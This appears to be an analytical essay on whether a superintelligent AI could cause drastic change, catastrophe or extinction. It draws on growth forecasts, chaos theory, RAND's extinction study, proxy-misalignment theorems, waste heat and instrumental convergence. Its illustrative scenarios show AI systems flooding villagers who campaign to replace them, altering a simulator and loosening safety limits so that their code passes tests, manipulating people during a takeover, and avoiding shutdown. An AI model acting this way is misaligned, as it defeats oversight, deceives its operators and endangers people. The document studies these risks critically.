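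Speed matters because people and their institutions would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century's events happening ten times as fast. In their version, physicists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test a bomb early in 1927. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Even if every invention were useful, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law would fall behind by thirty years' worth of technological change.

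However, a century of progress is an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the world could reach that average with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, if mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments advanced enough. A decade of great progress in mathematics would not by itself change the conditions on which human lives depend. Premise 1 therefore depends on how fast progress would be in energy, food, disease and weapons, where researchers usually have to build and test things.

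### An economy that builds its own workers

Factories today need workers, who can't be manufactured as machines can, so a firm that doubles its machines without finding more staff gets much less than double the output. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that capable robots would remove this limit, because machines could then mine the materials, make the parts and assemble more machines. They call the result an industrial explosion, and they think that, at current rates of building factories and robots, output could double every few years or even every few months. They cite living organisms, some of which double in days or weeks, as proof that faster growth is physically possible, but they do not claim to know how fast industry would grow.

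*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more exact estimate. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do the cognitive work people do, including controlling a robot, but he assumes no superintelligence and no new technology. He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Binder replaces the human workers in these tables with robots and computer chips, which the listed industries themselves produce. He then uses a method of the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

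He finds that output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. Most of the acceleration comes from reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because there would be nobody to staff additional factories. Even a tenfold increase in the price of the robots would barely slow growth. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

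A yearly doubling is the maximum, and it assumes an economy that makes almost nothing except more of itself. Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if half of output were reinvested. Growth would also start slowly, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. He expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. If it took four years, and each later doubling took 20 months, output would be about 24 times its original level after a decade. At present growth rates, that increase would take roughly a century or more. It is far smaller than the thousandfold increase that ten yearly doublings would bring, but it would still change nearly every landscape and every army.

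According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output across all types of robot doubles about every three years and cannot rise far above that trend until new factories open. The supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force at a robot's joint, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output. Gearbox manufacturers would have to expand enormously before robot production could reach tens of millions a year within a few years, as it does in Binder's model. Epoch AI expects the ceiling to rise as suppliers respond to demand, and not all useful robots are humanoid, so gearbox supply is more likely to slow the first few years of growth than to limit it permanently.

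Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, since everyone released from the other nineteen could do the remaining one. This argument works for a task like sweeping floors, but it is weaker for one that needs ten years of training or a licence that regulators rarely grant.

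### The limits of prediction

Some of the power people attribute to a superintelligence comes from the idea that it could calculate what will happen. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the state of everything and could work out the whole future from it. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain why no real system could do this, however intelligent. Many natural systems are chaotic, so small errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially.

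Suppose that the initial error is δ and that errors double every T days. Then

error after t days = δ × 2^(t/T).

If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L, it remains useful for

T × log₂(L/δ) days.

Better instruments add little to the length of a forecast, because it grows only with the logarithm of their precision. If measurements are 1,000 times more precise, the error can double about ten more times (log₂ 1,000) before the forecast fails. If errors doubled daily, the forecaster would gain about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more. Heninger and Johnson note that weather simulations become worse than a guess from past records after about ten days. Better measurements could extend this somewhat, but quantum uncertainty limits how precise any measurement can be.

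Many features of chaotic systems are still predictable. Weather records show how many wet days to expect in Lisbon next March, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day. A superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems the averages also shift unpredictably, so even this kind of forecast fails.

Readers of the post replied that intelligent agents rarely achieve their goals by forecasting far ahead. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees through the winter by measuring the temperature and responding, without predicting the weather. One commenter used Heninger and Johnson's own example of pinball, where small differences in the bounces soon make the ball's path unpredictable. A good player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the parts of the table where the bounces are most chaotic. Another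 commenter said that a well-designed machine asked to solve a problem would offer plans that did not depend on unpredictable events.

The reply is right about most human achievements. Farmers and generals, for example, succeed by adjusting as they go. But others in the same discussion pointed out that an agent can only correct its course while it keeps its access, and watchful opponents can cancel its adjustments. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate over long periods. If so, a manipulator would need repeated contact with its victim, and one commenter suggested that a stay in the countryside might be enough to undo its influence. This would offer some protection, but human swindlers do well with repeated contact, and many people consult AI systems every day.

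Chaos limits a superintelligence's ability to bring about one exact result years later, but it does much less to limit the size of the system's effects. A person who pushes a boulder down a mountain cannot predict where each fragment will land, but the village below is still in danger. Even a system trying to be careful could not foresee all the distant results of an action, and it might be unable to undo them.

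### Experiments, construction and materials

Physical work takes time that thinking cannot always shorten. If a trial has to follow patients for five years to find out whether a drug prevents heart disease, a million brilliant scientists will still wait five years. They can shorten the work around the trial. With enough money and volunteers, they could also test a hundred drugs at once and finish in five years what would take five centuries one drug at a time. But testing in parallel saves no time when researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next.

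MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect rapid progress anyway. AI researchers could re-examine existing data. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most informative ones. AI systems could direct people in running more experiments in parallel, and robots could later take over the laboratory work. Simulations could replace some experiments in fields such as materials science and robotics. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Determining them in the laboratory might have taken researchers millions of working years.

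AlphaFold also shows the limits of simulation. Its developers trained it on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, so it extended a large body of measurements. Where few measurements exist, a simulation may be precise but wrong, and only an experiment will reveal the error.

To allow for all this, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that physical limits would raise the required growth in AI research effort to 10,000-fold. Their conservative case still exceeds this by a factor of a thousand. But the allowance is a guess, and it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. A thousandfold surplus of thinking does not help in a field where nothing can replace a five-year trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that fields will differ, and after weighing these obstacles they call a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not",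 provided that nobody agrees to slow AI down.

Raw materials appear to be a weaker constraint. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output in Binder's fully automated economy, so even steep increases in its cost would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold, but an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that energy use could rise a hundredfold if people captured the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the world's oceans or deserts. At that scale, waste heat and damage to nature would become serious problems.

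How much automation people would permit is harder to model. Slow adoption and withheld access, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, would apply to robots and factories as much as to software. Binder expects regulation to slow an automated economy but thinks stopping it would be very hard, because any country that allowed one would become much richer than its neighbours. His input-output tables provide no evidence for this political prediction. Governments do sometimes give up profitable technologies, though the profits here would be unusually large.

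### Could an AI kill everyone?

There is much less evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction than about whether it could cause drastic change. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. His three-person team tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. The team examined how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as success.

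Vermeer's team judged that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads. The war would be catastrophic, but some people would survive and could rebuild the population. The team could not rule out extinction from engineered pathogens. However, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and the remaining difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but deliberate geoengineering with much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable if an AI organised it undetected.

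The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and that the attempt would fail if any was missing:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating after the people who maintained it had gone.

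Vermeer calls each scenario immensely challenging and says that none could happen by accident. This still allows for a disaster that no human intended, because the objective in his list is the machine's, and he thinks developers could plausibly create a system with all four capabilities without meaning to. His finding covers only deliberate attacks by three routes, so it does not settle whether people could die out as a side effect of something else.

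One objection to the study is that a superintelligence would not be limited to three weapons. Researchers can only examine methods they have thought of, and a much cleverer system might think of others. This is a fair reason not to treat the study as proof of safety. But the same objection could be made to any reassuring study, so it adds little evidence that extinction is likely.

A stronger reply is that conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country to take control of it. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch forces, defending a country of about nine million, surrendered within a day. A system trying to take control would similarly have to break people's ability or will to resist, which takes far fewer deaths than killing everyone. It might meet little resistance if it could shape what people believed. Once its control was secure, it could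 take as long as it liked to carry out any plan it had for the rest of humanity, and isolated survivors would no longer be an obstacle.

The comparison is also imperfect because the German army was already in the Netherlands and could occupy the cities that surrendered. A machine would need soldiers, robots or human collaborators to do the same, so it would still need Vermeer's second capability and much of his third. Robots may become easier to obtain. In a separate paper, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI systems, although it expects that existing security practices could reduce the danger if properly applied. Widespread robots would also make it easier for an AI to keep operating without people, which is now among the hardest of the four requirements to meet.

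### Large change, catastrophe and extinction

A superintelligence with broad access to the economy and no equally capable opposition would very probably change the conditions of human life within a decade or two. This holds even if the forecasts are wrong by a wide margin. If technology advanced at a quarter of the speed that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the world would still go through 25 years of progress in ten, and Binder reaches his yearly doubling without assuming superintelligence. "Almost certainly" is therefore reasonable if the AI has that access and no such opposition. If we don't assume those conditions, the probability of drastic change can be no higher than the probability that people grant such access or fail to prevent it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

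The evidence for catastrophe is weaker, because the growth forecasts estimate how much could change, not whether the change would be good. The same industrial capacity could produce millions of drones or build hospitals. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a burst of new technology to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, through new weapons and sudden shifts in military power. They also note that technology can protect people, for example by detecting new diseases early, and that the last century left the world richer and freer despite its wars. This evidence makes catastrophe a serious possibility, but we would need to know how the systems were likely to behave before calling it probable.

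The evidence shows only that extinction is possible. Vermeer's team found no easy way to cause it, but there were two ways they could not rule out. Neither the study nor the replies to it give a probability. Premise 1 does not need a probability of extinction, because change can be drastic without causing extinction.

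## How can a system do great harm without meaning to?

Suppose that an AI system runs a hydroelectric dam above a village, and that its goal is to generate as much electricity as possible. It has great power over the villagers and no feelings about them. It could ruin them in four ways:

- It could harm them as a means to its goal. The villagers are campaigning to have the system replaced, so it opens the sluices and floods them out. The plan works because it harms them.
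- It could foresee the harm and disregard it. A higher reservoir would yield more power and would also cover the village. The system predicts this and raises the water anyway, because houses don't count towards its goal. If the villagers had all moved away the week before, the plan would have worked just as well.
- It could fail to foresee the harm. The higher water soaks into a hillside, which slides into the reservoir and sends a wave over the dam.
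- It could mean well and make a mistake that nobody can undo. In this case, the operators have also given the system the goal of making the villagers better off. It concludes that they would be happier in a new town, talks them into moving and demolishes the old houses. They hate the new town but have nothing to go back to.

Some disasters are partly foreseen. At Vajont in Italy in 1963, a landslide into a new reservoir sent a wave over the dam and killed about 2,000 people. The engineers had seen the hillside moving but expected a much smaller slide.

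Only the flooding of the campaigners resembles malice, and even that requires no ill will. The system removes the villagers for the same reason it would clear silt from a turbine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain when a system would have such a reason. They compare a plan in which the system keeps running with one in which it accepts being switched off. If the first has the higher expected value by the standard the system uses to choose, that standard favours staying on, regardless of what the system feels, if anything. They add that staying on may not have the higher value, because the task might already be finished or the standard might itself favour obeying an authorised shutdown. They also note that a system trained with rewards does not necessarily try to maximise them once it is in use.

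Disregarded side effects require even less of the system, because the people harmed don't have to be in its way. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter has the best-known statement of this: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky argued that for a system whose only goal is to make paperclips, the opportunity cost of leaving people alive is the paperclips it could have made from them. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on a 2025 book about the subject, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if such systems use the world's resources for their own ends.

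Better forecasts would have prevented the landslide and might have shown that the villagers would hate the new town. They would not have saved the houses under the reservoir, because the system had already predicted that they would be flooded. Those houses would have been saved only if the system had given them some weight or somebody had stopped it.

The makers' good intentions don't rule out any of these routes to harm. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can produce a dangerous result without a malicious employee or a misaligned machine. If developers, managers, operators and regulators each check only part of a system, they may all miss a hazard that lies between their parts. Divided responsibility can also work well, though, when everyone knows who has the power to intervene.

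### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Ignoring something people value doesn't always damage it. The dam's control system could ignore the village choir without affecting its rehearsals. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when ignoring something leads to its destruction.

Their model describes the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so nobody can have as much as they like of everything, and each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall. A person gives a robot a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want that includes only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as possible.

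Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

A small example shows how this can hurt people. Let a be the village's supply of electricity and b its farmland, measured in units that the system can convert one for one by flooding fields. The villagers' welfare is

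W = ln(a) + ln(b),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each extra unit of something worth less than the one before, and it makes the last units very precious. The village starts with a = b = 4. The system values only a, and it can raise a by taking from b.

| Units moved from b to a | a | b | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1.95 |
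| 3.99 | 7.99 | 0.01 | −2.53 |

The system has the same goal in every row, and only its power to move things differs. A weak system that could move one unit would harm the villagers so little that they might not notice, and they might conclude its goal was harmless. Moving the last 0.99 units does more than five times as much damage as moving the three before them.

The minimum is not always a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which it is. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. If a law that the system could not get round protected three units of farmland, welfare would never drop below 2.71. Second, trade-offs must eventually stop being worthwhile. Formally, for any chosen level of welfare, the set of possible worlds in which people do at least that well must be compact, which means roughly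 that a big enough push in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or bad. If welfare were a + b, it would stay at 8 however much the system moved. Diminishing returns, as in the logarithm, are enough to meet this condition in many cases, and most things that people need have them. The second litre of water a day, for example, is worth far more than the two-hundredth.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but gives the system a proxy that contains only two of these. Whichever two it contains, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began. Anyone who tests such a system while it is weak will get encouraging results, because they will see only the early rise.

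The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, but in practice they often support one another. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep the workers fed and healthy. But this protects the workers only as long as the owner needs them, and the forecasts of rapid growth assume an economy that doesn't need workers. The theorem also assumes that the robot pursues one fixed proxy as far as it can and that nobody corrects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can avoid the result if it leaves the omitted attributes alone or if people keep revising its objective.

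Sienicki and Sienicki add that a proxy can differ from what people want without doing harm. Fahrenheit and Celsius readings differ, yet both rank the days of a week in the same order from coldest to hottest. A proxy is defective only if the plan that scores best on it would be unacceptable to people. They also warn against trusting a proxy merely because it has correlated with the real aim in the past. A hospital's waiting times may be a good guide to its quality until managers start working to reduce them.

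### Why competence makes it worse

In the village example, somebody thought about electricity but forgot about farmland. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks what would happen if a system's objective had nothing to do with human needs. It compares two robots. One is controlled by an untrained network, so it acts at random, falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and has an objective that scores its camera images at random. It would do everything it could to make the world match the highest-scoring images, which would probably look nothing like the world people live in. On this account, catastrophe comes from competence, and the untrained robot is harmless because it doesn't know how to change much.

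Their more realistic example is an AI system that writes and maintains software for an electricity grid. The company rewards it for fewer power cuts and for code that passes periodic tests on a simulator. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading is too high. The system therefore loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The number of power cuts falls, but the danger of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent system would not have got its changes accepted. The company could forbid these two tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

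They put this in mathematical form for objectives that judge only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. They ask how much information about human preferences such an objective must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. Under their assumptions,

information needed ≥ D ÷ p.

D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. The division by p reflects the fact that designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify acceptable ones for many different situations. For a coding system, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data and that the designers might need to describe millions or billions of them.

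Those figures are judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. In the simplest version of the model, suppose that one outcome in a million is acceptable, that p is also one in a million, and that the designers want an acceptable result 99 times in 100. D is then about 20 bits, and the formula requires at least 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. Developers already train AI systems on far more human text than that. This minimum may not be enough, but it becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are far rarer than one in a million.

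The model also assigns good and bad outcomes at random, so learning that a famine in one country is bad doesn't help predict whether a famine in the next is bad. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. Human preferences have much more pattern than that, and a system that learned the pattern would need less information. The proof is therefore better evidence about systems with nearly arbitrary objectives than about systems that have learned a good deal about people. A further theorem shows that even an objective containing very little information about human preferences can improve on doing nothing, if the system pursuing it has sufficiently limited power.

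Large changes also tend to harm people for a simpler reason, unless someone chooses them with people in mind. Human life depends on many conditions, including breathable air, moderate temperatures, clean water and soil that will grow crops. The present world meets them because humans evolved in it and then altered it to suit themselves. To avoid harming people, a change made for some other purpose has to leave every one of these conditions intact. Suppose there were 20 of them, and a large change had a 90 percent chance of sparing each. If the chances were independent, the probability that all 20 survived would be 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The true figure would be higher because the chances are not independent, since a change that spares the climate will probably spare the harvest too. But a larger change affects more conditions and is less likely to spare each one.

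### Ten doublings of energy use

Heat is an example of a physical harm that hardly depends on the system's goals. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, whether it goes to making steel or proving theorems. A system that used a great deal of energy could therefore warm the planet without producing any greenhouse gas.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts). Their figures for sunlight imply that the Earth receives about 173,000 TW, reflects 30 percent and absorbs roughly 121,000 TW. Humans therefore use about one six-thousandth as much energy as the planet absorbs from sunlight.

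The Earth keeps a steady temperature by radiating as much heat as it takes in, and what it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If machines add H terawatts of heat from sources such as nuclear fusion, the planet must warm until it radiates that as well. With an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (about 15°C), the equation that Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive from this balance becomes

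warming = 288 × [(1 + H ÷ 121,000)^(1/4) − 1].

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (TW) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 640 | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| 7 | 2,560 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 11.5 |
| 12 | 81,920 | 68% | 40 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. A rise of 12°C would make large regions too hot for placental mammals, including humans. At around 42°C, the planet could start to lose its water. Ten doublings would bring the Earth close to the point at which people could no longer live in much of it, and two more would bring it close to the point at which it could start losing its water. Many machines would tolerate 11.5°C of warming.

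The equation is crude, but it agrees reasonably well with more detailed work. For the amount of heat that a climate modeller projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36°C of warming, while his simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. It probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out further atmospheric changes that warming would cause. Waste heat is already measurable in places. According to *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from the American atmospheric research organisation UCAR, it amounts to 0.68 watts per square metre across western Europe, compared with a global average of about 0.04.

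At 2 percent growth a year, energy use would take about 350 years to double ten times, and Balbi and Lingam report an earlier estimate of around 10°C over the same period. An automated economy might get there much sooner. If energy use doubled every 20 months, as output does in Binder's model when half of it is reinvested, ten doublings would take about 17 years. Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3 to 15 percent a year, fast enough for ten doublings in under 50 years. But they extrapolate from recent growth in data centres, which used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and small industries often grow at rates that large ones cannot sustain.

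Solar power would reduce the warming, because a solar panel mostly collects sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. It adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers. On Balbi and Lingam's figures, a given amount of solar power adds at most 30 percent as much heat as the same amount from fusion or fossil fuels. Ten doublings would then cause about 3.6°C of warming. But even if the panels turned all the light they caught into power, they would cover 12 percent of the Earth's surface, an area equal to about 40 percent of its land, and the side effect would be the loss of farms and forests.

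A system could avoid both problems by using less energy or by moving its factories into space. Either would require it to give something up, and it would do that only if it placed some value on human life or if people could force it to. Yudkowsky and Soares use this mechanism in a fictional scenario in their book. According to a review on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for humans but not for factories. People would notice the warming long before that point, since seven doublings would add 1.5°C. The scenario therefore requires a system too powerful or too essential for people to stop, even once they noticed what was happening.

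### "It would know what we meant"

Many people find such scenarios absurd because they think a superintelligence would understand that nobody who asks for electricity wants the village flooded or the planet at 27°C.

This objection succeeds against one version of the worry. Bales and colleagues compare misaligned AI to King Midas and stories of golems and genies, in which a wish goes wrong because it is carried out literally. A system that misread its instructions so badly would not be very intelligent, and a superintelligence would probably interpret a request better than most human employees.

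But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. A tax adviser may know exactly what Parliament meant a law to achieve and use that knowledge to find a way round the law. An agent needs a picture of the world, to predict what its actions will lead to, and a standard for ranking the results. More intelligence improves the picture, but it changes the ranking only if the standard already depends on something in the picture, such as what people intended. The system that took the village's farmland would have taken it even if it had known the formula ln(a) + ln(b) perfectly, because it ranked outcomes by a alone.

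A sensible remedy is to build a system that aims to do what people mean, and a capable system would need its understanding of people to do this. But, as Wiener saw in 1960, its designers must be sure they have given it that purpose, and training by feedback doesn't guarantee that they have. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It picked up shields to protect itself, and it kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. Its behaviour had fitted the designers' purpose during training only because training always included monsters. A system may also acquire its goal early in training, when it understands little, and later discovering that its makers wanted something else would not by itself give it a reason to change.

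Yudkowsky criticised as a technical failure a proposal that machines should simply "want us to be happy and prosper". Even when everyone agrees on that purpose, much work remains, because a machine has to learn what happiness is from something it can observe, such as smiles or what people report about their lives. If it learns to value the smiles themselves, it will still value them after it understands that a smile can be fake.

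### Systems that learn from human language

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini raise a stronger objection in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They argue that some of the AI systems developers actually build learn enough from human language to make many of these failures less likely. A language agent is a program that is built around a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Its designers can state a goal in words instead of expressing it as a numerical reward or hoping that training instils it. The model interprets those words with common sense learned from human writing. People can also read the agent's plans and see what it is about to do.

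Marklund and colleagues' model gives this argument some support, because their theorem covers only objectives based on outcomes. It does not apply when developers train a system to imitate what people write or do, since they are then judging its actions directly. A system that copied a good dam manager would leave the village alone because good managers do, without calculating what a village is worth.

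The protection weakens once developers reward the system for results, such as solving a problem or completing a task. They have a strong incentive to do so, because a system that only imitates people cannot easily do what no person knows how to do. But a language model that has learned human common sense may also learn from this training that some shortcuts are rewarded. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that the industry's current methods produce. An agent's written goals might also matter less than they appear to if the underlying language model has acquired tendencies of its own.

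Human writing records ambition, cruelty and a great deal of indifference as well as kindness, so a system that learned human aims from it would not necessarily learn the best ones. People with ordinary aims hunted the passenger pigeon to extinction without hating it.

In this example, a system with even a little concern for people would avoid the worst of the harm, though not all of it. Suppose the system maximises ln(a) + w × ln(b), where w is the weight it gives to farmland. The villagers themselves would set w at 1. If w is 0.1, the system stops when a is about 7.27 and b about 0.73, and the villagers' welfare is 1.67. That is well below the original 2.77 but far above the −2.53 they suffered when the system ignored farmland and had nearly unlimited power over it. If w is only 0.01, their welfare falls to about −0.47.

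Concern of this kind makes a system less likely to harm people deliberately or to ignore harm it foresees. It does less to prevent harm caused by ignorance. A dam system that cared about the villagers as much as their families did could still misjudge the hillside, and the more water it could move, the more people its mistake would drown.

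## Does the danger depend on which goals the system has?

A dam system's goal matters a great deal to the villagers, because a system that gave their farmland even a tenth of the weight they give it would spare them the worst of the harm. But nobody knows in advance exactly what goals a superintelligence would have, so some writers treat it as one of many possible minds and ask what most of those minds would do.

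### Orthogonality and convergence

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes Bostrom's 2012 statement of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at finding good means to an end. On that definition the thesis is hard to deny, because a driver's skill at finding routes doesn't determine where the driver wants to go.

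The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept the thesis in this sense. They argue that a system could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals. They think such a system would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have had this kind of intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity anyway.

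The thesis is only about which goals are possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely, or that a superintelligence will probably want something strange. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. Premise 4 requires only that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals, which follows if the thesis is true.

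Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means help with most goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom's list of these means consists of self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as forms of power. Bostrom's example was a system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. If it expected to calculate more of them by destroying humanity than by cooperating, he wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

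Sharadin points out that philosophers have usually drawn more hopeful conclusions from the same idea. John Rawls, for example, argued that people with very different life plans would all want certain basic goods, and used this to explain how they could agree on principles of justice.

Instrumental convergence has exceptions. A system whose goal is to do nothing has little use for money. Bales and colleagues also cite Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control its successor's goals.

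Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that discussions of convergence often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

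Bostrom treats Goal Pursuit as a consequence of Goal Realization. Thorstad doubts that the first follows from the second, and he argues that a prediction of catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a much stronger claim than either.

### Three outcomes against one

Agents with many different goals might prefer to have more options. Suppose, for example, that a company will build either an observatory, a hospital, a casino or a prison on an island, and an AI system must first choose the lease. A broad lease permits any of these except the prison, and a narrow lease permits only the prison. We don't know the system's goal, so we treat each building as equally likely to be its favourite. The system will choose the broad lease unless it likes the prison best, so 75 percent of its possible goals favour the broad lease.

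The same reasoning applies to being switched off. If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to any of 999 others, staying on is better for 99.9 percent of goals.

These percentages depend on how we count outcomes. If the prison could have any of seven designs and the system cared which, there would be ten outcomes, and only 30 percent of goals would favour the broad lease. Any general theorem therefore needs a rule for comparing sets of options.

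### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied such a rule. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state gives a reward, and the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward possible after this discounting.

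Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting from s. R(s) is the reward for starting there, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. If the agent can either stay where it is or settle in one other state, the starting state's power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

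"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function, reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting versions make each action optimal. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right-hand side contains a copy of everything on the left plus something more. If a version makes going left better, swapping the rewards between the left-hand states and their copies produces a version that makes going right better. Each version that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many versions favour right as favour left.

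Turner and colleagues' main theorem concerns agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Most reward functions lead these agents to the larger of two sets of lasting outcomes, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, if a ghost on the left would end the game, going right is optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

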